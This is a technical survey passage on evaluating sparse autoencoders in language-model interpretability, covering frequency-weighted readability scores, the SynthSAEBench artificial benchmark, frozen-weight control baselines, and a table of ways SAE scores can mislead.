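An average auto-interpretability score normally gives every latent the same weight, however often it is active. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that this can hide a serious problem. An SAE could have a huge number of latents for specific pairs of words, plus a few unreadable ones that do all the reconstruction, and still get an excellent average. They recommend also reporting a weighted average,

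$$S = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

where $s_i$ is a latent's score and $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which it is active. Suppose 9,900 latents are active on 0.001% of tokens and score 0.9, while 100 are active on 20% of tokens and score 0.1. The plain average is 0.89. But an average token activates 20 of the unreadable latents and only 0.1 of the readable ones, so the weighted average is 0.10. The weighted score is much closer to what someone would find by picking a sentence and reading its active latents.

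The team used this score to test a change to JumpReLU SAEs. The usual penalty depends only on L0, so one latent active on 20% of tokens costs as much as 200 latents active on 0.1% each. The new penalty for a latent is proportional to

$$p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}$$

With $p_0$ = 0.1, the single frequent latent receives a penalty of 0.6, and the 200 rare ones together receive about 0.2. This penalty removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction slightly worse. Plain averages of readability showed no clear pattern across designs. By weighted averages, most SAEs became less readable as L0 rose, but the modified SAEs eventually became more readable, which the team could not explain.

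A better weighted score doesn't necessarily mean a better SAE. The team warns that the penalty might just split an unreadable latent into several rarer, equally unreadable ones. Frequent latents may also represent something real that nobody has managed to interpret. Weighting also does not solve the problem of random models, because a latent for a common word such as "the" is both frequent and easy to describe.

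### Artificial data with known features

The standard version of *SynthSAEBench*, the artificial benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. It imitates several properties that make real activations difficult:

- **Frequency:** A few features are common and most are rare.
- **Hierarchy:** 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is, and two features directly under the same parent cannot occur together.
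- **Correlation:** Each sample starts with a set of correlated random numbers, one per feature, and a feature is present if its number exceeds a threshold. For a feature that occurs in 1% of samples, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.

The SAEs have 4,096 latents, which is fewer than the number of true features, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. One score pairs latents with true features and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. Another is the F1 score of each latent as a detector for the feature it most resembles.

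Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on both measures, despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, showed the opposite pattern. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance while the other designs explained less, even though the matching pursuit latents matched the true features less well. Their flexible encoder could evidently exploit accidental overlaps between features. This is strong evidence against judging SAEs by reconstruction alone, because the experiment changed only the amount of overlap and allowed direct comparison with the true features.

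The ranking of designs is less certain. When Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on the same artificial data as *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs came last. At an L0 of 20, the average cosine between true features and their closest latents was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for TopK. At an L0 of 100, it was 0.38 for Matryoshka and 0.83 for TopK. These results are not comparable with those in *SynthSAEBench* despite the shared data, because Korznikov's team used its own training settings and a different matching score, and the main comparison in *SynthSAEBench* does not include TopK.

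Several results agree with those on language models. Linear probes beat SAE latents, Matryoshka SAEs are good detectors despite poor reconstruction, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well. But researchers had already seen these patterns in real models, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so the settings are partly guesswork.

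Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reasonably describe the benchmark as a minimum requirement. Every feature in it is a single direction, as SAE training assumes, so a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model. They also conclude that SAEs are limited by their design and training, not by this assumption about features. That holds for their artificial data, but in a real model both the SAE and the assumption could cause failures.

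### Control protocols

The appendix to the study of frozen weights by Korznikov and colleagues sets out a minimal protocol for anyone who uses standard scores to argue that a new SAE design learns meaningful features:

1. Train the three partly random SAEs (frozen decoder, frozen encoder and soft-frozen decoder) on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE. Draw the frozen decoder's directions to match the covariance of the real activations, and the starting directions of the other two uniformly.
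2. Evaluate all four SAEs on every measure used in the argument.
3. Repeat with several seeds where possible.
4. Report the gap on each measure instead of an overall pass or fail.

One of the group's SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a single A100 GPU. Training four SAEs with three seeds each would take about 144 hours, which most research groups could manage but is not trivial.

Small gaps will be hard to interpret if the tests are noisy. In the group's experiments, the trained SAE's lead was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, but only 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for editing. Its lead over the frozen decoder in one-latent probing on Gemma-2-2B was 0.029, less than the 0.035 that Chanin found necessary for single runs of that test. Averaging over three seeds helps, but switching to the 113 datasets would probably help more.

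The soft-frozen decoder also needs a higher minimum cosine similarity than the protocol's 0.8. When the group raised the minimum to 0.95, explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, and the probing score only from 0.659 to 0.637.

Even with these controls, evaluations still need the routine comparison with random models and the measures of how abstract the latents are that Heap and colleagues recommend. A normally trained SAE might easily beat its frozen versions by learning clean latents for single words, yet score no better than an SAE trained on a random model.

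### Use of the proposals in 2026

*SAEBench* gained a version of the 113-dataset study's probing test after publication, and the 2026 paper that introduced Shaped SAEs also used the study's datasets. Gerasimov and colleagues included a GPT-2 with random weights in their study of which latents recur across seeds, much as Heap's team had recommended.

Three 2026 papers on SAE evaluation follow the proposals only in part. Korznikov and colleagues used their frozen controls and the artificial benchmark, but did not randomise the language model. Most of their comparisons across sparsity levels use only one seed, and their readability score is an unweighted average. *SynthSAEBench* uses five seeds for each setting and a supervised probe as a strong baseline, but no frozen controls. Chanin included SAEs with random weights in the artificial tests but not in those on Gemma, and also used unweighted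 readability scores.

### Failures that the proposals would catch

The table lists the main ways an SAE's score can mislead. Label leakage occurs when the correct answers influence a result in an unintended way, for example when a researcher chooses latents using the test data or when the text itself reveals the label. The *SAEBench* team tried to prevent one such leak by skipping the first 150 characters of program files, where a licence notice might reveal the programming language.

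| Failure | What would catch it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak baseline | Supervised dictionaries, or the quiver-of-arrows test | Frozen controls and rankings of SAEs do not include the best rival method |
| Label leakage | Separate test data; in part, a random-model control | A giveaway that only a trained model represents would remain hidden |
| Dictionary size | Frozen controls with the same number of latents | A loosely frozen control can still learn |
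| Random structure | A random-model control with a measure of abstractness | Similar averages can hide different latents |
| Unstable latents | Matching latents between SAEs with different seeds | Stable scores do not show that the latents are stable |
| Absorption | The first-letter test and artificial hierarchies | Other concepts may behave differently |
| Frequent unreadable latents | Frequency-weighted scores | Splitting them may improve the score without making them meaningful |
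| No latent for an unnamed concept | None on a real model | Labelled tests cover only concepts that someone has thought of |
| Features that are not single directions | None | The artificial data contain no such features |
| Little help with discovery | None | Good scores on known concepts may not carry over |

The gap in the last row matters most for choosing between designs, because the best evidence for SAEs comes from discovery. A test of discovery could follow the experiment that replaced the SAE in HypotheSAEs with other components. Developers could swap in each new SAE, leave the rest of the method unchanged, and count how many of the resulting hypotheses hold up on new text.
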